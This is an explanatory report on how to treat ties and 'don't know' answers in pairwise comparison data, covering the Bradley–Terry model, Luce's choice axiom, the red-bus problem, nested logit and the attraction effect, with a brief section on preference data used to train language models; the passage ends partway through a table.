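# Indifference and "don't know" answers in pairwise comparison data, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

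## What is a pairwise comparison, and what can be done with an answer that names no winner?

A pairwise comparison is a question that shows a person two options and asks which is better. In two examples from Agresti (1992), wine tasters say which of two brands of chardonnay they prefer, and fashion designers feel two fabrics and name the softer. People who help train chatbots read two replies to the same request and pick one. An analyst can use many such answers to rank the options or to estimate a number for the strength of each.

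Some people asked to compare two options say that the two are equal, that they cannot tell, that they don't know, or that neither will do, and some skip the question. These are all undecided answers. An answer that names one of the two options as better is a decisive answer. The standard model for comparison data handles only decisive answers, so an analyst who has collected undecided ones must choose how to treat them, and that choice changes the result.

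### Why people compare instead of rating

A pairwise comparison avoids differences in how judges use a rating scale, because the same judge sees both options and needs no scale. When people score each option by itself, say from 1 to 5, one judge's 3 may be another's 4, so averaging their scores mixes differences between the options with differences between the judges. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put an absolute value on one thing.

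Recent experiments mostly support Thurstone. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and recruited 51 lawyers to judge them. Each lawyer scored the answers to some tasks against an expert's checklist and compared the answers to other tasks in pairs. The rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order (1 would be a perfect match), and the rankings from checklist scores 0.150. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7. However, the better answers also tended to be longer. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed which answer in a pair was longer, and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better answers, beyond what chance would give, was associated with length. Some of the 0.908 correlation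 may therefore reflect lawyers choosing the longer text.

Paintings give a cleaner test because the same experts both compared and rated the same pictures. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts, five for each of three genres, to judge 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings scored 0.795 on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement when they compared paintings and 0.697 when they rated them. The ratings were still useful because a comparison shows which of two paintings is better but not whether either is good. The researchers used the ratings on which the experts agreed to place the ranking on the 1–5 scale.

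### Choice probabilities and log-odds

People disagree with one another, and the same person may pick A today and B next week, so models of comparison treat an answer as partly a matter of chance. The choice probability of A against B is the probability that a person, or someone picked at random from a group, names A. If 75 of 100 tasters name A and 25 name B, the natural estimate is 0.75.

The odds of A over B are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins, here 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.10. An even split gives log-odds of 0, and swapping the two options only changes the sign, so B's log-odds over A are −1.10. Under the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions, the log-odds of A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C.

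### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives every option a positive number, its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

In this model, if options A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, P(A beats B) is *a* / (*a* + *b*) and P(B beats A) is *b* / (*a* + *b*). The odds that A beats B are the ratio of these probabilities, *a* / *b*, so the log-odds are ln *a* − ln *b*. An option's score is the logarithm of its strength, so the log-odds are the difference between the two scores. Doubling every strength leaves these differences and the probabilities unchanged, so analysts usually fix one strength at a convenient value and measure the others against it.

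Suppose the strengths of A, B and C are 6, 3 and 1. A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, B beats C at 3 to 1, and A beats C at 6 to 1, which is 2 times 3. The core of the model is that odds multiply along a chain in this way. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, retrace I. J. Good's 1955 argument that if this rule holds for every three options, the Bradley–Terry formula follows. Real preferences may not follow the rule. The same formula can also be derived from Luce's choice axiom, an assumption about what happens to the odds between two options when the set of available options changes. This derivation matters most for undecided answers.

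The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Elo ratings that chess players use today are closely related to it. Thurstone's model replaces the logarithm of the odds with a transformation based on the normal curve. Hamilton and his co-authors note that the two models usually fit data about equally well.

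Nobody observes strengths directly. Analysts estimate them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the observed answers as probable as possible. Each answer that prefers A to B contributes a factor of *a* / (*a* + *b*), each answer that prefers B to A contributes *b* / (*a* + *b*), and the likelihood is the product of all the factors. With the 100 tasters, writing *p* for *a* / (*a* + *b*), the logarithm of the likelihood is

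75 ln *p* + 25 ln(1 − *p*).

It peaks where 75 / *p* = 25 / (1 − *p*), that is, at *p* = 0.75. With only two options, the fitted probability is therefore the observed share of wins. With more options, a computer adjusts all the strengths together until each option's expected number of wins matches its actual number. The analyst can then use the strengths to compare options that were never compared directly. If A beat B in 6 of 9 comparisons, and B beat C in 6 of 8, the fitted strengths are again in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, and the model predicts that A would beat C six times in seven.

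If A has never lost, the procedure can't give a finite estimate of its strength, because raising that strength always makes the data more probable. Hamilton and colleagues state the condition that prevents this: however the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten an option in the other.

An undecided answer contributes no factor to this product, because the probabilities of the two decisive answers already sum to 1, leaving none for a third.

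### How comparisons train AI

The formula is also central to training language models on human judgment; Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call it the predominant approach to learning from comparisons. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the usual steps. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, by maximizing the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the picks. This pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. Finally, they tune the language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.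 Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. If a language model balances score and penalty optimally, the difference in score between two answers is proportional to the difference in how far tuning has raised each answer's log-probability. Developers can therefore use the log-probability difference in place of the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, and fit the language model directly to the comparisons. With either method, the standard training example consists of a prompt, a winner and a loser.

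### Five treatments of an undecided answer

An analyst can deal with undecided answers in five ways.

1. Forbid them. In a forced choice the person must name A or B. The textbook by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work on language models that used an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. An even number of points leaves no middle to sit on, whereas a five-point scale has "tie" at its centre.

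2. Drop them. The analyst deletes the undecided answers and fits the model to the rest.

3. Count each as half a win for A and half a win for B, the half-win rule. Chess tournaments score draws this way. Yang and colleagues did the same when two legal answers received equal checklist scores; their comparisons were forced choices and could not produce a tie.

4. Give them their own probability. A larger model predicts three outcomes instead of two. The statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in this direction in 1967, and Zhao and colleagues fitted a later extension to their painting data, since their experts could answer "tie".

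5. Ask again. The researcher returns to the same person, perhaps with more time or a request to say which way they lean, or puts the question to someone else.

A single study can combine these treatments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games. A person could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers split an "equally good" answer half and half between the clips, and left the pair out of the data when the person could not compare them.

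A forced choice does not always keep undecided answers out. Castura (2018), in *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation*, traces how a standards body changed its advice on consumer tests used to support product claims. The 1998 guide had interviewers pose a forced choice but accept "no preference" from anyone who volunteered it. By 2016, the guide put "no preference" on the ballot. Under both editions, analysts redistributed these answers so that they could treat the data as having two outcomes.

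### A hundred people

Suppose that 100 people compare A and B. Of these, 48 say A, 32 say B, and 20 say "don't know".

Dropping the 20 people who named no winner leaves 80, of whom 48 chose A. That is 60%, with odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.405. Under the half-win rule, A has 48 wins plus 10, or 58 out of 100, which gives odds of 58 to 42 and log-odds of 0.323.

Each figure corresponds to a guess about how the missing 20 would have chosen. Dropping them gives A the same share as if they had split 12 to 8, like everybody else. The half-win rule gives A the share it would have if they had split 10 to 10. Asking again could produce either split or something quite different. A's share could range from 48%, if all 20 chose B, to 68%, if all 20 chose A, so the decisive answers alone do not settle which option would lead if everyone chose. A model with a third outcome can keep the 48, 32 and 20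 as they are, but the analyst must still decide what the 20 imply about the strengths of A and B.

The two percentages are close here because most people chose A or B. If 6 people had said A, 4 had said B and 90 had said "don't know", dropping the "don't know" answers would still give A 60%, while the half-win rule would give A 51%.

The treatment of undecided answers also affects how sure an analyst can be that there is any preference. The market researchers Baumgardner and Tatham discuss the usual significance test, which divides the gap between the two shares by the gap that chance alone would typically produce. By convention, a result above 1.96 counts as a real difference. With 48 people choosing A, 32 choosing B and 20 undecided, dropping the undecided gives 1.79 and the half-win rule gives 1.60. Some of the researchers' colleagues instead divided the undecided people in proportion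 to the decisive answers, which adds 12 to A and 8 to B. A's share is 60%, as with dropping, but the test is now calculated as if 100 people had chosen, when only 80 did. The result rises to 2.00, which counts as a real difference. Baumgardner and Tatham call this practice "especially dangerous".

The difference between 0.405 and 0.323 does not shrink as the survey grows. With 80 decisive answers, it is well within the sampling error on the log-odds, which is about 0.23. If 10,000 people answered in the same proportions, the error would fall to about 0.02, but the two figures would still be 0.08 apart. More data of the same kind cannot show which figure, if either, is right. The rest of this report addresses that question.

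## Why does Luce's choice axiom allow "don't know" answers to be dropped?

In the example of 48 people for A, 32 for B and 20 undecided, dropping the undecided gives A 60%. A would also get 60% in a forced choice if removing the "don't know" option left the odds of A over B at 3 to 2. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on an assumption of this kind, in work published in 1957 and 1959.

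### The axiom and the ratio rule

Luce's axiom connects what people pick from a full menu with what they pick from part of it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, give it in Luce's 1957 form. For a menu of coffee, tea and milk, it requires that

P(coffee, from the full menu) = P(coffee or tea, from the full menu) × P(coffee, from coffee and tea alone).

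If 80% of a café's customers order coffee or tea from the full menu, and 60% choose coffee when only coffee and tea are available, then under Luce's choice axiom 48% (0.8 × 0.6) should order coffee from the full menu. The same rule must hold for every menu, every subset of it and every option in that subset.

Dividing this equation by the matching one for tea cancels the 80%, so the odds of coffee over tea are the same with or without milk on the menu. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that this statement about odds is equivalent to the original equation wherever the odds exist. It is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives" because milk is irrelevant to the odds between coffee and tea.

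Luce proved that if neither option in any pair is certain to win, the axiom holds exactly when every option has a positive strength and

P(option) = its strength / the total strength of everything on the menu.

Under the ratio rule, an option's probability of being chosen is its strength divided by the combined strength of all the options on the menu. The rule implies the axiom, because the odds between two options are then the ratio of their strengths, whatever else is available. The axiom also implies the rule. Let each option's strength be its probability on the largest menu. By the axiom, its probability on a smaller menu is that strength divided by the combined strength of the options that remain. On a menu of two, the ratio rule is the Bradley–Terry formula.

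The rule also follows from a model of noisy judgment like Thurstone's, in which each option has a fixed score, chance adds noise to it, and the person names the option that comes out highest. Thurstone used normally distributed noise. If the noise on each option is instead drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the high side, the result is exactly the ratio rule. Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this finding to Holman and Marley and gives a proof that converts each noisy score into a waiting time, so that the highest score becomes the shortest wait. Each option then works like an alarm clock that rings at random, at a rate equal to the option's strength. The chance that a particular clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

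Yellott also found a milder assumption that leads to Gumbel noise. If someone chooses from *k* identical cups each of coffee, tea and milk, it seems reasonable that the chance of ending up with coffee should be the same for any *k*. If it is, and the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the noise must be Gumbel and Luce's axiom follows. This reasoning covers only menus that copy every option equally often. Copying just one option produces the red-bus problem, in which the axiom fails.

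### What two-option data can test

For pairs alone, Luce's axiom implies the pattern already seen in the Bradley–Terry model: odds multiply along a chain of options, so log-odds add. This is the product rule, and it takes its name from an equivalent form:

P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C).

One side of the product rule is the chance that a person gives the circular answers A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other side is the chance of the reverse circle. With strengths of 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, both chances are 1/14. The product rule therefore allows people to contradict themselves, but they must be equally likely to do so in either direction.

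An analyst who has asked only two-option questions can test the product rule, but not the claim that the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added, because testing that claim requires questions with more than two options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) call Luce's axiom "vacuous for binary choice" in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*.

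A good fit to pair comparisons is therefore weak evidence about choices among more than two options. Yellott describes a rival theory that Dawkins published in 1969, in which each option has a threshold and the person picks at random among the options whose thresholds a fluctuating level of excitation has passed. Dawkins's theory, Luce's axiom and Thurstone's model all fitted Dawkins's many pair comparisons about equally well, because they make nearly identical predictions for pairs. Their predictions differ for three options. Under Luce's axiom, the least popular option loses share when the middle one gets stronger, whereas in Dawkins's theory its share stays the same as long as the middle option remains in the middle. So a Bradley–Terry model that predicts forced choices well may still be wrong about what happens when "don't know" is added as an option.

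To test that, a researcher needs overlapping menus. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extend the product rule to any closed chain of options in which each option shares a menu with the next, and prove that the ratio rule fits a set of data if and only if all these chains balance. The shortest relevant chain here goes from A to B on a menu that includes "don't know" and back to A on a menu that does not. It balances only if the odds of A over B are the same on both menus, so the researcher has to ask the question both with and without a "don't know" option.

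### Arrow's condition of the same name

The economist Kenneth Arrow also used the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a condition on voting rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) formulates it as the requirement that the group's ranking of A against C depend only on how each person ranks A against C. Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet both this condition and a few other modest-looking requirements.

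Suppose three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then change their minds about B, so that their rankings become BAC, CAB and BCA. The first voter still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A. A majority vote between A and C therefore puts C ahead both times, and Arrow's condition requires their order to stay the same in this way. If a first place instead earns two points and a second place one, A and C tie on three points each before the change, but C leads A by three to two afterwards. This points system breaks the condition because opinions about B have altered the order of A and C.

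Arrow's condition is a standard for designing voting rules, and it considers what happens when people's preferences change but the options don't. Luce's axiom is a hypothesis about how the same people choose when the available options change, and it can be false.

Arrow himself contributed to the confusion. He motivated his condition with a candidate who dies after the poll, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this example is most naturally read as removing an option without changing anyone's preferences. In 1977 Luce still called his axiom a "natural probabilistic formulation" of Arrow's principle, although the philosopher Paramesh Ray had classified the two differently four years earlier. A different principle that Arrow also studied, about a single chooser, gives Luce some support. Under this principle, someone who would pick an option from a menu should still pick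 it after other options are removed. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that Luce's axiom is equivalent to this principle, applied to the options that have some chance of being chosen, together with the ordinary rule for conditional probability. Arrow's theorem about voting has no bearing on whether an analyst may drop "don't know" answers.

### The case for dropping

The analyst applies the axiom by treating "don't know" as a third option, D, with its own strength. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, does this for a poll with the answers Left, Right and Other, where Other can include "don't know". Pollsters sometimes follow such a question with a "push" question that allows only Left or Right. Under Luce's axiom, the ratio of Left to Right answers must be the same for both questions.

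Give A, B and D strengths of 3, 2 and 1.25. The total is 6.25, so the ratio rule predicts 48% for A, 32% for B and 20% for D, as in the example of a hundred people. Among decisive answers A's share is 48/80, or 3/5. In a forced choice, with D gone, it is 3/(3 + 2), which is also 3/5. In general, if the strengths are *a*, *b* and *d*, A's share of the decisive answers is

[*a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*)] / [(*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *d*)] = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

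The strength of D cancels, however large it is.

The likelihood separates in the same way. Write *q* for the probability that a person names a winner at all, and *p* for the probability of picking A, given that the person names a winner. The logarithm of the likelihood of the hundred answers is

[80 ln *q* + 20 ln(1 − *q*)] + [48 ln *p* + 32 ln(1 − *p*)].

The second bracket is the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the 80 decisive answers. If D can have a different strength in every pair, *q* can take any value whatever *p* is, so the analyst can maximize each bracket separately. The undecided answers then contain no information about *p*, and its best estimate is 0.60 with or without them.

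In the alarm-clock version of Luce's axiom, the undecided people are those for whom D's clock rang first. With clocks of this kind, the time of the first ring is unrelated to which clock rings first, so A's clock would still ring before B's for 60% of these people. If the same noisy impressions had decided a forced choice, about 12 of the 20 undecided people would have picked A and 8 would have picked B. With Thurstone's normal noise, however, the stronger option has a bigger advantage among people whose favourite of the two scores high, and those people are less likely to answer "don't know". Dropping the undecided would then exaggerate A's lead.

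"Don't know" may not belong in the same choice set as coffee, tea and milk, because it is a remark about those drinks. Luce's theorem doesn't show that a refusal to choose behaves like another option, so an analyst who treats it as one has added an assumption.

### What dropping throws away

If D has the same strength in every pair, "don't know" answers become informative, because people give them less often as the total strength of the two options rises. The following pairs differ a hundredfold in strength, and D has a strength of 1.25 in each.

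| Strengths of A and B | "Don't know" | A's share of decisive answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 71% | 60% |
| 3 and 2 | 20% | 60% |
| 30 and 20 | 2% | 60% |

Dropping the "don't know" answers in the first column leaves the correct odds for each of the three pairs, but these odds are identical, so they can't be used to tell the pairs apart. The experts who judged Chinese paintings had to rate the paintings as well as compare them to show whether a painting was any good. If D is constant, the rate of "don't know" answers would provide some of that information without separate ratings.

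The "don't know" option, D, can also link options that no comparison links. Suppose that people compare A only with B, and C only with E. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that the ratio rule fixes the relative strengths of two options only if a chain of overlapping menus connects them, so decisive answers alone can't determine how A would do against C. But suppose the first pair gives 48% for A, 32% for B and 20% for D, and the second gives 24% for C, 16% for E and 60% for D. Dropping D leaves both pairs at 60 to 40. If D is kept, A is 48/20, or 2.4, times as strong as D, and C is 24/60, or 0.4, times as strong as D. A is therefore six times as strong as C and should win a forced choice against it six times in seven.

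These gains depend on the demanding assumption that D's strength is constant. The rate of "don't know" then depends only on the sum of the other two strengths, not on how close they are. If D's strength is 1.25, for example, the rate is 20% both for strengths of 2.5 and 2.5 and for strengths of 4.9 and 0.1, although most people would presumably find the second pair much easier to decide. A constant D makes more sense for "neither is good enough" than for "they are equal", which is why models of ties such as Davidson's make a tie most likely between options of equal strength. An analyst with enough data can check the assumption, because a constant D implies that the odds of choosing A rather than "don't know" are the same whichever option A is compared with.

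### The condition that dropping needs

Dropping the undecided answers gives the right odds for a pair as long as people who would pick A in a forced choice are just as likely to decline as people who would pick B. This can be true when D's strength is not constant, and even when the product rule fails.

Let *p* now be A's share in a forced choice. Suppose that the people who would pick A decline at rate *s*, and the people who would pick B decline at rate *t*. The decisive answers for A are then a fraction *p*(1 − *s*) of the whole, and those for B are (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*). The odds among decisive answers are

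[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *s*) / (1 − *t*)].

Compared with a forced choice, dropping therefore shifts the log-odds by

ln[(1 − *s*) / (1 − *t*)],

which is zero only when *s* = *t*.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A when forced to choose. When "don't know" is allowed, 30% of those 60 decline to choose, as do 10% of the 40 who prefer B. That leaves 42 answers for A and 36 for B, so A's share falls from 60% to 53.8%, and its log-odds fall from 0.405 to 0.154, a shift of −0.251. If 40% of A's supporters declined instead, the decisive answers would split evenly, and at any higher rate B would appear to lead. A's supporters could plausibly decline more often if people are embarrassed to choose A or take longer to see its merits.

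Dropping undecided answers leaves the odds unchanged if supporters of both options decline to choose at the same rate. Even if nine in ten decline on each side, the only loss is in sample size. When one option leads, the half-win rule is correct only if supporters of the less popular option decline at a higher rate. With 48 answers for A, 32 for B and 20 undecided, ten of A's 58 supporters (17%) and ten of B's 42 (24%) must have declined for the rule to be right.

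The three counts fit a forced share of 60% if 20% of each side's supporters declined to choose. They fit a forced share of 65% equally well if 26% of A's supporters and 9% of B's declined. To find out which is right, a researcher has to press the undecided people for an answer or give a similar group a forced choice, as survey experimenters have done.

A "don't know" answer can be treated as missing data, where the missing item is the choice that the undecided person would have made. In 1976 Donald Rubin introduced the term "missing at random" for data in which the chance that an item is missing may depend on what the analyst has recorded but, given that, not on the missing item itself. If the analyst has recorded only which pair each person saw, this means that *s* equals *t* within each pair. The rate of "don't know" can still differ by any amount between pairs.

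An analyst who knows more about the respondents can sometimes correct a sample in which *s* and *t* differ. Suppose that 50 trained tasters and 50 novices compare two wines. Among the trained tasters, 80% would pick A and 10% decline to answer; among the novices, 40% would pick A and 50% decline. Within each group, declining is unrelated to which wine a person would pick. In a forced choice, A would get 60% overall. With declining allowed, the trained tasters give 36 answers for A and 9 for B, and the novices give 10 and 15, so A's share of the pooled answers is 46/70, or 66%. This is too high because novices, who mostly prefer B, decline more often. The groups are the same size, so the analyst can recover the 60% by computing A's share in each group and averaging the two. The correction works only if the analyst knows who is a novice, and only if novices who would pick A are as likely to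 decline as novices who would pick B.

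## When does the axiom fail?

The economist Gérard Debreu reviewed Luce's book in 1960 and objected to the axiom with an example about records. A listener choosing between a Debussy quartet and a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony picks the Debussy with probability 3/5. He picks it just as often when the alternative is a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under another conductor. He is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings.

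These answers fit the Bradley–Terry model, with a strength of 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven. When all three records are available, the axiom gives the Debussy a 3/7 chance, or 43%. A listener who usually prefers Debussy to Beethoven would then usually choose Beethoven, only because there is a second recording of the Beethoven, by another conductor. More plausibly, he first decides which piece he wants to hear, in which case the Debussy keeps its 60%.

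Later writers, notably the economist Daniel McFadden, moved the example to the daily commute, where it became famous as the red-bus problem. *Debreu’s choice model* describes a commuter who can drive or take a blue bus, and then a red bus arrives that is essentially identical to the blue one. If the commuter was equally likely to drive or take the bus before, the ratio rule now gives each of the three options a probability of one third, even though a new colour of bus gives nobody a reason to stop driving. Bierlaire’s *Nested logit models* works out this result for a car and two buses with equal travel times.

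| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the red bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| After, under Luce's axiom | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, more plausibly | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, the odds of the car over the blue bus have risen from 1 to 2, which the axiom forbids.

Adding near-copies of an option can reverse the order of two options. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, imagine a traveller who prefers a bus to a train 60% of the time, whatever the colour of the bus. If buses of three colours are available, the train might keep its 40% while each bus gets 20%. The train is then more popular than any single bus, although it loses to each of them in a pair. Under the ratio rule, with strengths of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train, the train's share would fall to 2/11 (18%).

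The ratio rule gives these results because a new option takes share from the existing ones in proportion to the share they already have. Steenburgh (2008), in *The Invariant Proportion of Substitution Property (IPS) of Discrete-Choice Models*, objects that a new laptop identical to one already on sale should take no share from a different laptop.

The axiom can also fail when options are similar but not identical. In an example from TFResource's *Nested Logit Model*, a course chapter on travel demand, 65% of commuters drive alone, 15% share a car, 10% take the bus and 10% take light rail. Improvements then raise light rail's share to 19%. Under the ratio rule, about 6.5 of the nine added percentage points come from people who drove alone and only one comes from the bus. But according to TFResource, most new rail passengers come from buses and shared cars, so a planner who trusted the rule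 would overestimate how many people would stop driving alone.

### Why similar options compete

The derivation of the ratio rule from Gumbel noise assumed that the noise on each option is independent, but the noise on the two buses is correlated. A commuter who wants to read on the way to work gives both buses a higher score that morning, and one who is carrying a heavy box gives both a lower score. On mornings when the car beats the blue bus, it usually beats the red one too, so the red bus attracts few drivers. Most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the blue bus.

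*Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, an entry in the manual for the statistics package Stata, advises that the axiom's plausibility depends on whether the noise could be correlated across options.

Shared features can also make the axiom fail when people compare only two options at a time. The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 1* give an example with three laptops, citing Mellers and Biagini (1994). Laptop X weighs 1.03 kg and costs $1,000, Y weighs 1.02 kg and costs $1,100, and Z weighs 0.45 kg and costs $2,000. A majority chooses X over Y, X over Z, and Y over Z, and the majority is largest for X over Y and smallest for Y over Z. No Bradley–Terry model fits this, because in the model the odds of choosing X over Z equal the odds of X over Y multiplied by the odds of Y over Z. Since a majority chooses Y over Z, people would have to choose X over Z more often than X over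 Y.

X and Y are so alike that the $100 probably decides the choice between them, whereas choosing between X and Z means trading weight against price. Thurstone's model can represent this with correlated noise, because whatever two options share cancels out when a person compares them. Suppose one option scores 1 higher than the other on average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, the better option wins 69% of the time. If shared features reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, it wins 98% of the time.

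### Models that allow for similarity

The most widely used repair is nested logit, which groups similar options into "nests". Let the car have strength *a*, the blue bus *b* and the red bus *r*, and put the two buses in a nest. The combined strength of the nest is

*N* = (*b*^(1/θ) + *r*^(1/θ))^θ,

where θ, the nest parameter, lies between 0 and 1. The car competes with the nest as a whole, and the buses then divide the nest's share:

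P(car) = *a* / (*a* + *N*)

P(blue bus) = [*N* / (*a* + *N*)] × [*b*^(1/θ) / (*b*^(1/θ) + *r*^(1/θ))].

If θ is 1, *N* is *b* + *r* and the ratio rule holds. The correlation between the noise on the two buses is 1 − θ², so it rises as θ falls. If all three strengths are 1, the car's share is 33% at θ = 1, 41% at θ = 0.5 and 48% at θ = 0.1, and it approaches 50% as θ approaches 0. If only one bus is running, *N* is the strength of that bus, so the choice between it and the car follows the Bradley–Terry formula for any θ.

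The analyst has to decide which options to group into nests. Four options allow thirteen two-level arrangements, and TFResource recommends using both judgment and statistical tests to choose among them. *Categorize and randomize* (2024) describes a more general model, by Kovach and Tserenjigmid, in which the nests can be inferred from people's choices. The axiom holds among options in the same nest, and its violations show the boundaries between nests.

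Some options do not fit into nests. Gul and colleagues give the example of an airline that flies to two destinations and has two rivals, one that flies only to the first destination and one that flies only to the second. A traveller who likes the destinations equally and does not care about airlines might choose the large airline 3/4 of the time against either rival alone, and half the time when all three are available. Luce's axiom would require 3/5 in the three-way choice. The large airline resembles both rivals, but they do not resemble each other, so an analyst who gives each airline a single place in a nest can't represent both resemblances.

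Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, used a model without nests. Its noise is normally distributed, as in Thurstone's model, and the noise on any two options can be correlated. But probit models of this kind have no simple formula for the choice probabilities, so software has to approximate them, typically by simulation.

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different model of how people choose, called elimination by aspects. A person picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. The person repeats this with other features until one option is left. A feature that all the remaining options share doesn't affect the choice, because it can't eliminate any of them.

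Suppose that being a car has a weight of 5, being a bus 4, and each bus's colour 1. Against one bus, the car wins half the time, since the bus's weights also add up to 5. With both buses available, the weights add up to 11, and the car wins 5/11 of the time. Each bus wins 3/11 of the time, with 1/11 from cases where its own colour comes up first and 2/11 from half the cases where "bus" comes up first. The car's share falls from 50% to about 45% because some people like the second bus's colour.

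### The attraction effect

In all these models, a new option takes share mainly from the options it resembles, but in practice it sometimes increases the share of an option it resembles. In 1992, Simonson and Tversky offered one group of people a choice between $6 and an elegant Cross pen, and 36% chose the pen. A second group could also choose another, less attractive pen. In that group, 2% chose the less attractive pen and 46% chose the Cross pen. The odds of choosing the Cross pen over the cash rose from 0.56 to 0.88. This attraction effect violates the axiom in the opposite direction from the red bus example. One explanation is that the inferior pen gives people a reason to pick the better one.

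Correlated noise can't explain this result. In any model where each option has a noisy score and the highest score wins, adding an option can never raise another option's share. This property is called regularity. Whenever the Cross pen has the highest of three scores, its score is also higher than the cash's, so the pen must win at least as often without the third option as with it. Nested logit, probit and elimination by aspects all satisfy regularity, so none of them can produce the attraction effect.

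*Discrete Choice & Applications* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2024) describes a model by Ragain and Ugander (2016) that can break regularity. The model starts from the probability that one option beats another in each pair. These probabilities determine a random walk among the options on the menu, and an option's share is the proportion of time the walk spends there in the long run. Analysts still use nested logit, though, for most data that break the axiom.

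### When "don't know" resembles one of the options

"Don't know" (D) can violate the axiom in the same way as the red bus. Suppose A would win a forced choice against B by 60% to 40%, and 20% of people answer "don't know" when they can. Dropping those answers preserves the 60–40 split if D takes 12 points from A and 8 from B, in proportion to their shares. If D resembles B, it will take more than 8 points from B, and dropping those answers will exaggerate A's lead.

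Nested logit shows by how much. Let A, B and D have strengths of 3, 2 and 1.25, and put B and D in a nest with θ = 0.5. Then 1/θ is 2, and the combined strength of the nest is

*N* = √(2² + 1.25²) = √5.5625 ≈ 2.36.

A's share is 3/5.36, or 56%. B and D split the remaining 44% in the ratio 4 to 1.5625, so B gets 32% and D gets 12%. Dropping D leaves A with 56/88, or 64%, but in a forced choice, where B is alone in its nest, A gets 3/5, or 60%. Adding D to the forced choice lowers A's share by 4 points, about 7% of A's supporters, and B's share by 8 points, about 21% of B's supporters.

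If D is instead in a nest with A, with the same strengths and the same θ, dropping D gives A 58%. The sign of the error therefore depends on which option D resembles. The half-win rule is not reliably better: it is more accurate than dropping D when D is close to B, where it gives A 62%, but less accurate when D is close to A, where it gives A 57%.

The error is largest when D is an exact duplicate of B. A keeps its 60%, while B and D get 20% each. Under the axiom, dropping D would raise A's share to 75%, but the correct share is still 60%.

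"Don't know" can plausibly resemble one of the options when that option is cautious. Suppose a survey asks patients whether they would rather have an operation now or wait and see how the illness develops. Patients reluctant to commit to surgery may be about equally comfortable answering "wait and see" or "don't know", while those eager for the operation would rarely choose either. Dropping the "don't know" answers would then make surgery look more popular than it would be if every patient had to choose. Something similar could happen when people compare two chatbot replies, one that gives a definite answer and one that lists considerations and recommends asking an expert. Judges who like the careful reply may also be the ones who hesitate to name a winner.

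The attraction effect would be harder to correct for, because it changes the answers of people who name a winner. Suppose offering "don't know" makes some of B's supporters switch to A. An analyst who later persuades every undecided person to choose will still not recover the result of a forced choice, because the people who switched are not among the undecided. Experiments that pose the same choice with and without "don't know" could test whether it ever has this effect.

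### Judges who each obey the axiom

A group can break Luce's axiom even if every member obeys it. For example, 200 judges might be split evenly into two types, all choosing between A, B and declining to answer (D). For the first type, A, B and D have strengths of 8.1, 0.9 and 1, so these judges decline 10% of the time and pick A in 90% of the comparisons they answer. For the second type, the strengths are 0.9, 2.1 and 7, so they decline 70% of the time and pick A in 30% of the comparisons they answer.

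| | A | B | "Don't know" | A's share in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hundred | 81 | 9 | 10 | 90% |
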